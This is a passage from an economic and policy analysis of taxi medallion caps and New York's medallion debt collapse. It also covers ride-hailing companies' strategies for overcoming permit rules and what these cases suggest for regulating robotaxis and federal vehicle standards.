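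At 5% interest, a medallion price of $1.26 million made sense under a permanent cap only if the medallion earned $63,000 a year in rent or buyers expected the rent to grow. If the cap had a 5% chance of failing each year, the medallion would have needed to earn $126,000 a year. Buyers and lenders at the peak were counting on the cap to last.

Long loans had helped to hide the cost of such bets for years. Schaller and Gilbert found that when the price of an individual medallion rose from $100,000 to $125,000 in 1987, monthly payments stayed at $1,490 because lenders extended the typical loan from seven years to ten. Buyers therefore paid about $54,000 more in total. Schaller and Gilbert considered the longer loans a minor drawback because few medallions changed hands. In the following decades, prices rose tenfold and borrowing became central to the crisis.

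The cap then lost much of its effect as ride-hailing companies expanded without medallions. In the cities that Anil and Ellison studied, medallion prices levelled off soon after Uber arrived and later fell steeply, and sales often dried up before prices fell. Owners who had borrowed against their medallions could not repay, and many went bankrupt or lost their medallions to lenders. Roger Bertling, who teaches at Harvard Law School's predatory lending clinic, called the lending "modern-day indentured servitude" (Brooklyn Eagle, 2025). Six professional drivers in New York City died by suicide in 2018.

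New York announced a Medallion Relief Program in 2021, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *2023 Office of Financial Stability Annual Report*. The programme gave owners grants of $20,000 or $30,000 towards their debts, and the city agreed to guarantee many of the remaining loans. According to the commission's *Office of Financial Stability Annual Report 2024*, by the end of 2024 lenders had forgiven $473 million of debt for 2,042 owners, an average of about $232,000 each, and the programme had paid out $66 million in grants.

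Even after the relief, 419 of the loans with a city guarantee were at least 90 days in default in February 2025, the taxi commission's chair, David Do, told a council hearing (citymeetings.nyc, *Overview and impact of the taxi medallion owner relief program*, 2025). He said the commission had always expected some owners to walk away once the city took on the guarantee. *Testimony by Bhairavi Desai, Executive Director of New York Taxi Workers Alliance* (2025) reports that about 200 other loans were still outside the programme when it closed, because most of their lenders had refused to join. Taxpayers and lenders have therefore covered part of the loss, while people who sold before the collapse have kept their gains.

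At the end of 2024, 3,885 of New York's 13,587 medallions, more than a quarter, were in storage. With so many unused, the cap no longer limits the number of cabs on the street. Philadelphia's medallions have also fallen in price, from about $77,000 in 2005 to about $15,000 in March 2025, according to the Philadelphia Parking Authority's *Applications Completed in March 2025* (2025).

The collapse confirms Tullock's prediction that late buyers would bear the losses. It also shows why officials find a cap hard to loosen once people have paid for medallions. A decade before the peak, Kay (2004) wrote in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis* that New York could not deregulate its taxis without wiping out owner-drivers' savings, but ride-hailing later wiped them out anyway.

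### What happened when governments opened entry

If caps mainly enrich owners, removing them should bring more cabs and lower fares. The evidence clearly shows more cabs, but it is mixed on whether fares fall.

The best-known American study is a 1984 report for the FTC by Mark Frankena and Paul Pautler. They reviewed economic theory and the results in thirteen cities that had loosened their taxi rules in the late 1970s and early 1980s, including Seattle, San Diego and Phoenix. They found no plausible theoretical argument for limiting the number of cabs, and recommended maximum fares as a better answer to the problems that open entry sometimes caused. In a 1986 filing, the FTC also cited a study for the US Department of Transportation, which estimated that limits on entry and on fare discounts cost passengers nearly $800 million a year and left the taxi industry with 38,000 fewer jobs. If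 that is roughly right, limits on entry protected people already in the trade partly by keeping others from becoming drivers.

The OECD paper and the Irish economist Sean Barrett describe four cases:

| Place | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle, 1979 | Open entry, and firms set their own fares | Fares fell by about 5% or not at all; cabs queued at the airport; a freeze on new licences in 1984; licences worth up to $175,000 by 2007 |
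| Indianapolis, 1994 | Open entry, with tighter rules at the airport | Active cabs doubled; new firms charged 7% to 10% less; wages and profits fell |
| Ireland, 2000 | The High Court ended limits on taxi numbers | Taxis rose from 3,913 to 11,630 in two years |
| Minneapolis, 2007 | 45 extra licences a year, with no limit from 2011 | Permit owners sued to block the new cabs |

Barrett's *Regulatory Capture, Property Rights and Taxi Deregulation* traces Ireland's limit on taxi licences to 1978, when the government gave in to pressure from licence holders that included street blockades. The price of a Dublin licence rose from €4,400 in 1980 to €114,000 in 2000. About 1,500 Dublin drivers rented their licences, and renting a car and licence took half of the average fare revenue. Late at night, passengers often waited more than 90 minutes for a cab.

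In 1999 the Irish government planned to give every Dublin licence holder a second licence and to issue another 500 to people without one. Kay called giving new licences to existing holders ingenious because it would soften their losses. Four private-hire drivers challenged the plan, and in 2000 the High Court rejected it because it shut out people who were qualified to work in the trade. The judgment opened the market completely. Irish judges also ruled that the holders had no right to compensation, since anyone who accepts a licence accepts that the law governing it may change. But a government-backed hardship panel later endorsed payments to them. Barrett's figures show that the old cap had created a severe shortage, but we can infer little about drivers' earnings from the tripling of the number of taxis.

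Supporters of entry limits point to cities that deregulated and later restored some controls. The legal scholar Paul Dempsey studied 21 American cities that had wholly or partly deregulated before 1983. According to the review *The Revolving Door*, he found many new cabs, but also higher fares, lower driver incomes, worse service and more congestion. Price Waterhouse's *Analysis of Taxicab Deregulation and Re-Regulation* (1993), which the taxi industry paid for, reports that most cities that had fully deregulated later brought back some control over entry. Seymour's independent history also finds that most North American cities restored many of their rules. The Cato Institute's *Seattle Taxis* credits that city's reform with lower fares and more jobs, but also reports side effects that led to partial re-regulation.

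Re-regulation is weak evidence that open entry failed passengers, because owners and drivers who lose from open entry have a strong reason to lobby against it. Cities also didn't keep the records needed to tell whether passengers were worse off. Only San Diego documented a change in waiting times for dispatched cabs, which fell from 10 minutes to 8. The OECD paper concludes that less can be learned from the American experiments than one might hope.

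### Street hails and dispatched trips

Separating the two main kinds of taxi trip resolves much of the disagreement. Passengers who hail a cab on the street, or take the first one in an airport queue, cannot compare prices or drivers, so a cab gains nothing by charging less. If the fare is high enough to attract new drivers, they join the queue without competing on price, and it grows until each driver carries so few passengers that the job pays no better than others. Drivers use up the rent by waiting, so it does not go to passengers.

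A passenger who books by phone or app can choose a company by its price and reputation, and a company that answers slowly loses customers. In this booked market extra cabs improve the service, so limiting their number causes shortages.

Schaller (2007), in *Entry Controls in Taxi Regulation*, found in 43 communities in the United States and Canada that cab stands and street-hail markets without limits attracted too many cabs, and the quality of drivers and vehicles declined. Where people mostly phoned for a cab, limits often left too few cabs available. Frankena and Pautler also found more problems at cab stands than in dispatched service, but they would have lowered the maximum fare until the queue shrank. They and Schaller disagree more about whether a city should control the fare or the number of cabs than about what happened. The ITF's *(De)Regulation of the Taxi Industry*, the record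 of an international round table, reports little evidence that limits on entry lead to better use of taxis.

Robotaxis mostly work like dispatched cabs, since passengers book them by app. The strongest argument for New York's cap is that passengers hailing cabs on the street cannot shop around. That argument gives little support to a cap on robotaxis. Arguments about congestion still apply, because they do not depend on how passengers find a car.

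Another defence of valuable permits is that an owner who could lose one has a strong reason to behave well. This incentive works best when the owner is also the driver, and does much less to discipline a driver who leases from an investor.

Anil and Ellison compared the taxi rules of 250 American cities with the dates on which Uber arrived. Uber entered earlier where the rules kept competitors out, but safety rules had no such effect. This suggests that barriers to entry had left profits that a newcomer could take, although cities with such barriers may also have differed in ways the study did not control for.

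### What carries over to robotaxi permits

Because New York's owners could sell their medallions, buyers borrowed to pay prices that reflected expected future rent. To prevent this, Seattle and King County made new licences non-transferable, as did Minneapolis for the 45 it added each year. A ban on sales removes the market price, but holders can still collect the rent if leasing is legal, as they did in San Francisco with leases of $1,900. In 1990 New York's taxi commission adopted a partial remedy, requiring anyone who bought an individual medallion from then on to drive the cab. Within a few years, the share of individual-medallion cabs driven by their owners rose from about half to three-quarters.

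Permits that expire limit the damage in a different way. In the earlier example, a permanent medallion with $40,000 of yearly rent was worth $800,000 at 5% interest. A five-year permit that does not renew automatically would be worth about $173,000. The holder still collects rent for five years, but no buyer can lose more than that amount, and the government can change the number of permits when they expire. Stating in the permit that the rules may change would also strengthen the position the Irish courts took on compensation.

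None of these remedies works as well when the permit holder is a large company. A robotaxi operator doesn't need to sell or lease its permit, because it runs the cars itself and keeps the fares. Its shareholders could cash in by selling the company along with its permit. A rule that the owner must drive makes no sense for a car without a driver. Suppose a city caps robotaxis at 1,000 cars and the shortage lets each one earn $40,000 a year more than it needs to stay in business. An operator running all 1,000 would collect an extra $40 million a year, and it wouldn't have to share that money with drivers under a union contract, as New York's taxi fleets did.

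Human drivers could still gain from a cap on robotaxis, because it limits the cars that compete with them. New York's medallion system instead limited the cabs that taxi drivers had to lease, so its history shows who collects the extra profit in a capped service, but not how a cap affects workers outside it. If fewer robotaxis mean more trips for human drivers, those drivers may earn more for a time. With no cap on human drivers, the higher earnings would attract new drivers and shrink the gain.

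A city that wants the rent for the public has to charge for the permit, either by auctioning a fixed number of robotaxi permits or by setting a yearly fee for each car. In the years before 2007, New York auctioned company medallions for more than $590,000 each. The sales raised money, but they also gave the city a stake in high prices and left buyers exposed to a fall in value. The taxi commission now avoids forecasting medallion values or saying what they should be, its officials said in citymeetings.nyc's *Current medallion values and TLC's role in the market* (2025). Auctioning short-term permits would avoid most of these problems, because each bid would cover only a few years of rent. A yearly fee equal to the rent would reduce the permit's resale value to roughly zero, but officials would have to estimate the rent, and too high a fee could drive cars off the road. Without an auction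 or a fee, the first company to receive permits would keep the rent, as New York's taxi owners did after 1937.

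## The case that determined entrants get past permits: ride-hailing

New York's medallion cap lost most of its effect without anyone repealing it, because passengers moved to cars that needed no medallion. People who doubt that governments can control automation through permits conclude that a company with plenty of money and a popular service can start without permission, grow until a ban would anger voters, and then get the law changed. They argue that a city that refused robotaxis would gain a year or two at most, and might lose its say over the terms.

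Ride-hailing is the natural test of whether permits can stop determined entrants, because nearly every large American city licensed taxis when Uber and Lyft arrived. The companies mostly succeeded. *Uber Über Regulation* found that regulators approved ride-hailing in 31 of the 40 largest US cities (77.5%). Organised taxi interests made approval somewhat less likely but rarely prevented it. Some governments did successfully enforce their permit requirements, and their experience is more useful for thinking about robotaxis.

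### Starting without a licence

In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Barry and Pollman (2016) use the title phrase to mean starting a business that depends on changing the law and planning for that change from the outset. Companies have always lobbied, but usually to protect a business that was already legal. Uber's business was legally doubtful in most cities from the start.

Ride-hailing companies began by operating without waiting for permission. Uber started in San Francisco in 2010 as UberCab, an app for summoning a limousine. That October the city's transport agency and the CPUC ordered it to stop. Limousines had to take bookings in advance, and the complaint seems to have been that UberCab let them work as unlicensed cabs, according to Techdirt's *Company Making Cab/Limo Rides More Efficient Ordered To Stop* (2010). The company shortened its name to Uber and kept operating. In 2012 Lyft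 and a smaller company, SideCar, went further and let people carry passengers in their own cars, and Uber soon did the same with UberX.

Taxi laws left ride-hailing companies some room to operate. As Anil and Ellison explain, most cities defined a taxi as a car that could pick people up on the street or wait at a cab stand. Cars that passengers booked ahead faced much lighter rules, or none. That distinction made sense when booking meant a phone call and a wait. Once an app could bring a car in a few minutes, a booked ride did almost the same job as a street hail, and the cap on cabs no longer covered the whole market it was meant to limit.

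The second step was to deny being a transport company. Uber told the CPUC that it supplied software, and that a state law exempted internet services from the commission's control. It compared itself to Google, which had not become a power company by releasing an app that showed households their electricity use. Lyft and SideCar argued that their passengers' payments were voluntary. The commission rejected these arguments in its *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013). It said that Google took no money from the households, whereas Uber collected the fare, kept its share and passed the rest to the driver, much as a limousine dispatcher would. On voluntary payments, it cited its 1965 ruling on a skating rink owner who wanted to drive customers to the rink, which held that even a free ride counted as transport for compensation if it brought the owner business.

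Uber lost that argument, but by then nearly three years had passed since the first order to stop, and the companies had spent that time adding drivers and passengers.

### Paying the fines

Fines did little to slow them. In November 2012 the commission fined Lyft, SideCar and Uber $20,000 each for operating illegally, listing among other things that they had filed no evidence of liability insurance and had not enrolled drivers in drug and alcohol testing, according to CPUC (2012). A company will keep breaking a rule of this kind as long as:

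expected fines and legal costs < value of staying in the market

Three years later, investors valued Uber at more than $60 billion, which is three million times the fine.

Regulators can also fine the drivers, who have much less money and would normally be easier to deter. After France passed a law against UberPop, Uber's service using unlicensed drivers, the company removed that pressure in Paris by repeatedly reimbursing drivers for their fines, and it kept advertising on the radio. Barry and Pollman report that the head of Uber in France said the company told drivers to come to it if they were fined.

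### Calling on the riders

Meanwhile the company subsidized rides to grow faster. It cut fares by 25% in San Francisco and Los Angeles and made up the difference to drivers. Barry and Pollman treat this as a political strategy as much as a pricing one, because each new customer might complain if an official took the service away. They borrow the phrase "too big to ban" from the press to describe the company's aim.

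This could work quickly, as it did in Virginia. When the state's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop operating in 2014, Uber sent its Virginia customers the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds of them wrote within days. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transport secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. Uber received a temporary permit some weeks later. In Illinois, 25,000 people signed a petition against a restrictive bill in its first hour, and the governor vetoed the bill.

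The best-known fight was in New York in the summer of 2015, when Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting the growth of ride-hailing fleets while the city studied their effect on traffic. Uber offered free rides to people willing to attend a protest at City Hall. It also added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed a 25-minute wait for every car and linked to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days. Television advertisements featured drivers, many of whom described hard times before Uber. One said that millionaire medallion owners didn't need help but "people like us do". The mayor dropped the plan on 22 July.

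People disagree about whether this is democracy or a company buying its way around it. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024), a legal article that responds to Barry and Pollman, argues that the way these companies operate creates overlooked openings for democratic feedback. Public Citizen's *Disrupting Democracy* (2016) argues that money helped Uber expand in every case it examined. Both could be right about New York. Passengers plainly wanted the cars, especially in the outer boroughs where cabs were scarce, but they were reacting to a 25-minute wait that Uber had made up.

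### California's permit without a cap

Finally, the companies got a law that fitted their business. In 2013 the CPUC settled with Uber, Lyft and SideCar and let them operate while it wrote new rules. On 19 September it created a category for firms that use an app to connect passengers with drivers in their personal vehicles, called transportation network companies. Each firm needed a CPUC permit and had to check drivers' criminal records, train them, ban drugs and alcohol, and carry insurance.

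Two details in the decision did the most to open the market. First, state law let these companies carry only passengers who had arranged the trip beforehand, and the CPUC ruled that downloading the app and entering a location counted as arranging a trip. It set no minimum time between booking and pick-up. The International Association of Transportation Regulators had proposed a minimum of 30 minutes, which would have made the apps useless for most trips. Second, the CPUC classed the companies as charter-party carriers, which the state regulates, whereas California's cities regulate taxis. Los Angeles had sent the three companies cease-and-desist letters in June 2013, according to LAist. By the time the state's plan appeared, the city had a new mayor, who welcomed it. The general manager of Yellow Cab of Los Angeles complained that the state was letting a new category "carve off what has historically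 been taxi-cab trips".

Uber's *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* (2013) praised the proposal, understandably, because the new permit did not limit the number of cars. Ride-hailing's victory in California was only a partial defeat for permits. The companies still had to hold operating permits with real conditions on safety and insurance, but the government gave up control over how fast they grew.

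Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, find the same pattern across American cities, state legislatures and courts. In their account, a newcomer first gets away with ignoring the existing rules, which nobody repeals, and politicians then write separate rules for it. They call this "challenger capture", because Uber largely got the terms it wanted. Stigler's theory does not fit this well, since the established industry lost.

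Drivers got little from the new rules. By August 2016, 34 states had passed laws on ride-hailing, and *Labor Platforms and Gig Work* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2017) notes that rules on labour were conspicuously missing from them. Uber resisted most regulation, but it fought hardest against rules that would give drivers the rights of employees or restrict the supply of drivers. A government using permits to protect workers would want both kinds of rule.

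Taxi owners could have pushed for labour terms to raise Uber's costs, but they didn't because most cab drivers had been independent contractors since the 1970s and the owners did not want to change that. Uber's drivers were scattered, worked very different hours and rarely met. Even the largest protest that Collier and colleagues describe, by more than a thousand New York drivers in the autumn of 2014, won only the reversal of a policy that made drivers of premium cars accept cheaper trips, while Uber's fare cuts stayed in place. In legislatures, drivers mostly depended on unions and other organisations to speak for them, or on Uber, which mobilised them against limits on its own growth.

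### Austin and the state override

In December 2015, Austin's city council decided to require fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers. Uber and Lyft collected enough signatures to force a referendum on replacing the rule with a weaker one and spent more than $8 million on the campaign, but on 7 May 2016, 56% of voters sided with the council. Two days later, both companies switched off their apps in the city. Smaller services that accepted fingerprinting, including a new non-profit called RideAustin, took over some of the business.

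Austin's rule survived a large campaign aimed at riders and held for a year, until the state removed it. On 29 May 2017, Texas governor Greg Abbott signed a law that moved the regulation of ride-hailing from cities to a state licensing department. The state required criminal record checks but not fingerprints. Uber and Lyft returned to Austin the same day.

Austin's experience is evidence that ride-hailing companies do not defeat permits through popularity with riders alone. It also shows that a city can win the public argument and still lose the power to regulate, because companies that lose in one city can take the dispute to a state legislature where that city has only a few seats. Other states also limited local regulation of ride-hailing, often with less conflict. The National League of Cities, which represents city governments, counted 37 that had done so by early 2017. In Massachusetts,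 where a 2016 state law took over most regulation of ride-hailing, a federal judge dismissed the Boston taxi owners' complaint of unequal treatment for largely the same reason as in the Cambridge case, according to Wyman.

### New York's second attempt

After New York's failed attempt in 2015, the city council voted on 8 August 2018 to stop issuing new licences for ride-hailing and other for-hire vehicles for one year, except for cars that can carry wheelchairs. The taxi commission later extended the pause. The council also told the commission to set a minimum pay rate for drivers, which took effect on 1 February 2019.

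New York City kept the power to license ride-hailing cars and drivers, which Los Angeles and Austin lost. Uber's cars needed no medallion, but each one needed a for-hire vehicle licence from the taxi commission, and each driver needed a commission licence too. When Lyft tried to open in the city in July 2014 with ordinary private drivers, the state attorney general and the city went to court. Lyft opened two weeks later using only drivers licensed by the commission. When New York State legalised ride-hailing in the rest of the state in 2017, it left the city's system in place. So by 2018 the city already licensed every ride-hailing car, and could limit the fleet by refusing to issue new licences.

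The politics had also changed. In 2015 Uber could present the cap as a favour to medallion owners, and had drivers ready to say so on television. By 2018 several taxi drivers had died by suicide, traffic had slowed, and drivers' organisations supported a limit. Uber drivers also stood to gain from the package because it included a pay rule.

The cap came late, however. Wyman cites a report that Uber's New York fleet grew from 7,000 cars to 16,000 as it pushed into the taxi market in 2014, and by 2017 ride-hailing cars outnumbered yellow cabs by four to one. By the time the council acted, medallion owners had lost most of their money. The freeze also gave existing for-hire licences a scarcity value. Drivers without a licensed car had to rent from someone who had one, much like cab drivers leasing a medallion.

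### How the pay rule worked

The taxi commission could not simply set an hourly wage, because drivers are paid by the trip and spend much of their time waiting. It therefore set a minimum for each trip and adjusted it for the waiting:

minimum pay for a trip = (miles × $0.631 + minutes × $0.287) ÷ share of working time with a passenger

The per-mile rate was for the cost of running the car, and the per-minute rate was for the driver's time. In 2019 the commission put the share of drivers' time spent with a passenger at 58%. A 7.5-mile, 30-minute trip therefore had to pay the driver at least ($4.73 + $8.61) ÷ 0.58, or $23. Over a typical working hour, this came to $17.22 after expenses. That roughly matched the $15 minimum wage for employees once payroll taxes were taken into account (Ghasemi, de Ruijter and colleagues, 2025, *Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets*).

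The division gives companies a reason to limit drivers' idle time. If drivers spent only half their time with passengers, the company would have to pay $26.68 for the same trip. Under the old arrangement, an extra driver on the road cost Uber nothing and shortened passengers' wait.

Higher pay drew in more drivers, who then competed for the same trips. Uber and Lyft raised fares and began to lock some drivers out of the app at quiet times. The lockouts hurt part-time drivers most, and the higher fares reduced demand. Ghasemi and colleagues simulated these effects in Amsterdam, with 2,000 travellers and 200 drivers choosing each day between two competing platforms and other options. Without a pay rule, drivers earned about €12.50 an hour. A guaranteed minimum 20% above what they could earn elsewhere raised that to €14.20, and the platforms' fares settled at €1.60 a kilometre instead of €1.40.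 When the platforms could lock drivers out, those who still had work earned more, but many others lost theirs.

The model is small and was not fitted to New York, so its numbers are only illustrative. The mechanism is still believable, and it complicates the distinction between pace and terms. New York set a term on pay, and the companies responded by rationing work themselves. A city that wants good pay and wants to choose who gets the work probably has to control both pace and terms.

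### London's refusals

London licenses every company that takes bookings for private-hire cars, and Uber had held a licence since 2012. On 22 September 2017 Transport for London, the city's transport authority, refused to renew it. The authority said Uber was not "fit and proper" to hold a licence, citing among other things its failure to report serious crimes properly and the way it arranged drivers' medical certificates and background checks.

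Uber appealed and, as the law allowed, kept operating. By the time the case reached Westminster Magistrates' Court in June 2018, the company accepted that the refusal had been justified but argued that it had since reformed. The court gave it a 15-month licence with conditions. Transport for London then granted only two more months, and refused again on 25 November 2019 after finding at least 14,000 trips by unauthorised drivers who had put their photographs on other people's accounts. The court overruled the second refusal in September 2020 and gave Uber an 18-month licence. In March 2022 Transport for London itself gave Uber a 30-month licence.

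Uber's cars never stopped running in London. A company that can operate while it appeals, and can fix its problems before the hearing, will usually end up with a licence, so a permit is unlikely to keep it out. The licence was more effective at changing how Uber behaved. Uber reorganised its British management, changed how it reported crimes to the police and tightened its identity checks because a court was going to ask about them on a fixed date. Short licences made that pressure regular, but they did not affect the number of cars, which Transport for London had no power to cap.

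### Where permits held

Barry and Pollman expected criminal penalties to deter companies more than civil fines, because a company can treat a fine as a running cost but executives take the prospect of prison personally. Their example is mobile payments, where some American states make it a crime to transfer money without a licence and start-ups have been much more cautious. France became a test of this idea in 2015. Uber was still paying drivers' fines there when police detained two of its executives, and it suspended UberPop within days, in early July.

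The level of government that makes the rule also matters. American taxi law is local, so a company can start in friendly cities, wait out an unfriendly mayor, and keep operating elsewhere in the country if several cities shut it out. Political influence also costs less at the local level. Two months before New York's 2013 mayoral election, all the candidates together had spent about $30 million, compared with roughly $7 billion for the 2012 federal elections. In Germany, taxi licensing rests on a national statute, and a Frankfurt court banned UberPop nationwide in March 2015. *Regulating Uber* (Thelen 2018) compares Germany with Sweden and the United States and finds three very different responses to the same company. Responses across the rich democracies ranged from a warm welcome to outright bans.

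Regulators also have more leverage over a company once it holds a permit. In January 2016 the CPUC fined Uber's subsidiary $7.6 million for failing to hand over data that its permit required (CPUC 2016). The company had 30 days to pay or lose its licence to operate in California. In 2012 the commission had fined Uber $20,000 but could threaten little else, because Uber had no licence to suspend.

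The cases suggest that a permit requirement holds up against a rich and popular entrant when it already covers the way the entrant works, when officials can stop the cars or take action against the people in charge, and when no higher government steps in. New York met all three conditions in 2018. Austin met the first two but not the third, and its requirement did not hold up.

### What the old rules did to Uber's arrival and to taxi drivers

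Strict taxi rules may even have attracted Uber. Anil and Ellison, whose study of 250 American cities found earlier entry where rules kept competitors out, assume that Uber entered a city once it expected to make money there:

expected profit = the city's characteristics + log of time − the cost of operating there

In this model, profit rises with time, so every city eventually becomes worth entering, and anything that makes a city more profitable leads to earlier entry. The researchers scored each city's taxi rules on safety, operations (such as fixed fares or compulsory radio dispatch) and barriers to entry (such as licence fees, minimum fleet sizes or a requirement to prove public need). Uber had entered 161 of the cities by the end of the period studied.

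At any given moment, Uber was about three times as likely to enter a city with the highest barriers as one with the lowest, after adjusting for other differences between the cities. The effect on profit was about the same as multiplying the city's population by 2.6. This result appears in only some versions of the analysis. Population, density, wages and public transport explain most of the timing of Uber's entry. Among individual rules, the best predictor was a fare fixed by the city, which suggests that Uber gained from being free to change its prices.

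The finding does not carry over directly to robotaxis. Uber profited from the barriers because they restricted its competitors and not Uber, whereas a robotaxi permit restricts the entrant itself, so a strict one raises the entrant's costs. But if a city tightly capped cabs and ride-hailing cars while the state let robotaxis in freely, the two policies together would recreate the conditions that made strict cities attractive to Uber.

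The old permits failed to protect taxi drivers, who lost income more clearly than work. *Drivers of Disruption?* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2017) used the staggered timing of Uber's entry into American cities to compare places with and without it. Hourly earnings of taxi drivers on a payroll fell by about 10% relative to those in cities without Uber. The number of payroll jobs did not fall, and the number of self-employed drivers rose sharply.

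Drivers on a payroll are a minority of American taxi drivers, however, and the self-employed group mixes people who leased cabs with people who had just signed up with Uber. The study is therefore weak evidence about career drivers who leased, the group that medallion owners charged most heavily. Collier and colleagues report a sharp drop in the number of taxi drivers in American cities, which the employment result could easily hide. Ride-hailing also gave drivers who left their cabs other driving work, which robotaxis do not.

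### Whether robotaxi companies could do the same

Barry and Pollman counted Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo, as regulatory entrepreneurship alongside Uber, because Google entered the business intending to persuade states to open their roads. Unlike Uber, Waymo has mostly asked for permits before starting service, and it would find Uber's approach hard to copy for practical reasons.

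Uber grew as fast as people could download its app, because drivers supplied their own cars. Barry and Pollman list this ability to expand quickly among the main conditions for the strategy, and say that it fails where growth needs slow and heavy investment. A robotaxi company has to pay for and equip every vehicle, and keep depots to charge and clean them. Waymo grew quickly to about 4,000 cars by September 2026, but that national fleet was a quarter of the number Uber had in New York alone by early 2015.

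Robotaxis are also easy to find, because they carry visible sensors and belong to a fleet under one company's control. In 2013 a regulator who wanted to stop UberX had to catch thousands of private motorists one at a time, in ordinary-looking cars. A robotaxi company can't pass a fine or a crash claim to an independent contractor, because no contractor is driving.

Uber tried launching without permission again with self-driving cars, and failed within a week. In December 2016 it began carrying passengers in San Francisco in 16 such cars without the testing permit that California's DMV required, arguing that the cars did not count as autonomous because an employee sat at the wheel and supervised. The DMV revoked the registration of all 16. Uber had used much the same style of argument in San Francisco in 2010, but this time the state could take the cars off the road with a single administrative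 decision. A company can still move to a state with a friendlier government, as Uber did when it took the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them.

Grey areas remain in the permit rules. In 2025 Tesla began carrying passengers around San Francisco in cars that largely drive themselves under a human driver's supervision, using California's permit for ordinary charter-party carriers. The service falls outside the robotaxi rules because a driver is in the seat. It gives Tesla a list of local customers before the company has asked the state for permission to remove the driver.

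Robotaxi companies can rally their riders much as Uber did, since they have an app on each rider's phone and know where the rider travels. But a company has few riders in a city that hasn't let it in. Uber dealt with this in Portland, Oregon, by opening across the river in Vancouver, Washington, and telling Portlanders how close it was. It later launched in Portland without approval and collected more than 7,000 signatures in four hours. A robotaxi company could lawfully start in the suburbs of a reluctant city, but launching in the city without approval would put its cars at risk of seizure. A city therefore has the most power to refuse or bargain before the first paid ride.

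Robotaxi companies also lack the people who made Uber's advertisements work. Uber could show immigrants and laid-off workers who depended on the app to pay the rent, but those same drivers now oppose robotaxis. Robotaxi companies can show a blind passenger who can travel alone for the first time, or a family injured by a drunk driver. These stories may well persuade legislators, but the companies do not have thousands of local people whose income depends on the service.

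Of the ride-hailing companies' tactics, lobbying the state government is the easiest for robotaxi companies to copy. Texas removed Austin's rules after the city had won its vote, while Pennsylvania passed its law on driverless cars in 2022, years before Philadelphia's council began holding hearings about Waymo. A robotaxi company that gets such a law first never has to break a local rule, and the city may have no permit to refuse. This route is slower and more respectable than Uber's, and it needs no fines, petitions or lawsuits, but it can fail. New York's governor had to withdraw the plan for robotaxis outside New York City. Drivers in the state were already organised, partly because of what Uber had done to them.

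## The case for national rules and direct help for workers

Texas took over ride-hailing regulation from Austin, and Pennsylvania gave its transport department control over driverless cars. Business groups, federal officials and much of the vehicle industry want to go further and have the national government decide whether an automated vehicle is safe, after which no city or state could hold it back. Some economists also doubt that permits are the right tool. They accept that robotaxis will hurt drivers, but would rather compensate the drivers than keep the service from everyone else.

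### Why judge safety once

A robotaxi's brakes, sensors and software are the same in Phoenix as in San Francisco. If Arizona and California each examine them, the two states duplicate the work and may reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wants "a single national standard" to replace the present "patchwork", according to its *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) also argues for clear national rules to prevent a patchwork.

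Statistics give this argument some force, because fatal crashes are rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in 2016 how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers:

miles needed ≈ 3 ÷ human death rate = 3 ÷ (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

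An agency that pooled every fleet's miles would get that evidence much sooner than a state that looked only at its own roads. This supports creating a national crash database, but California can use Arizona's figures and still make its own decision.

Supporters of national rules also say that having many separate permit systems favours the largest firm. More than 35 states have their own rules on automated vehicles, according to AlgeriaTech News' *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*. If satisfying each state cost a company $2 million in staff, lawyers and reporting, 35 states would cost it $70 million. That would be $17,500 a car for a company with 4,000 cars, about the size of Waymo's fleet, and about $667,000 a car for a company with 105.

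The example exaggerates the problem, because a small company doesn't enter 35 states at once. Robotaxis also rarely leave their metropolitan area. Different rules in Texas and California mean extra paperwork for a robotaxi company, but an automated truck driving between the two states has to follow both sets of rules on one trip. The case for uniform operating rules is therefore much stronger for trucks than for taxis.

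Some cities want federal rules too. San Francisco has little power over Waymo, and in July 2026 its mayor, Daniel Lurie, backed a bill by Congressman Kevin Mullin to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) links the proposal to a series of incidents in which Waymo cars stalled and needed towing. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the city's transit and public safety officials also support it.

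### How federal vehicle law works

NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set measurable requirements for parts such as brakes, lights and mirrors. A manufacturer generally may not sell a vehicle or put it into interstate commerce unless the vehicle meets every applicable standard, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026).

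Because manufacturers certify their own vehicles, the agency doesn't test or approve a new model before it goes on sale. It checks some vehicles afterwards, investigates defects and can order recalls. The term "vehicle approval" therefore describes the American system only loosely, but it fits Europe, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone sells it.

Many of the standards assume a human driver. A robotaxi built from an ordinary car can meet them if it keeps its steering wheel and pedals, but the maker of a vehicle without a brake pedal needs an exemption. The law offers four grounds for one, and robotaxi makers mainly argue that complying would stop them selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. NHTSA must also find that the exemption serves the public interest, and may attach any terms it considers appropriate. Congress limits exemptions on this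 ground to 2,500 vehicles a year and two years at a time, although a company can ask for a renewal.

### Zoox's exemption

Amazon's subsidiary Zoox builds an electric vehicle with two rows of seats that face each other and no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox first certified the vehicle itself as meeting the standards, but NHTSA disagreed and opened an inquiry. In its 2025 request for an exemption, Zoox said it had relied on a "reasonable and logical reading" of the standards. It also said it would keep its robotaxis on the road while the agency decided, and it did, as Uber had in London during its own dispute.

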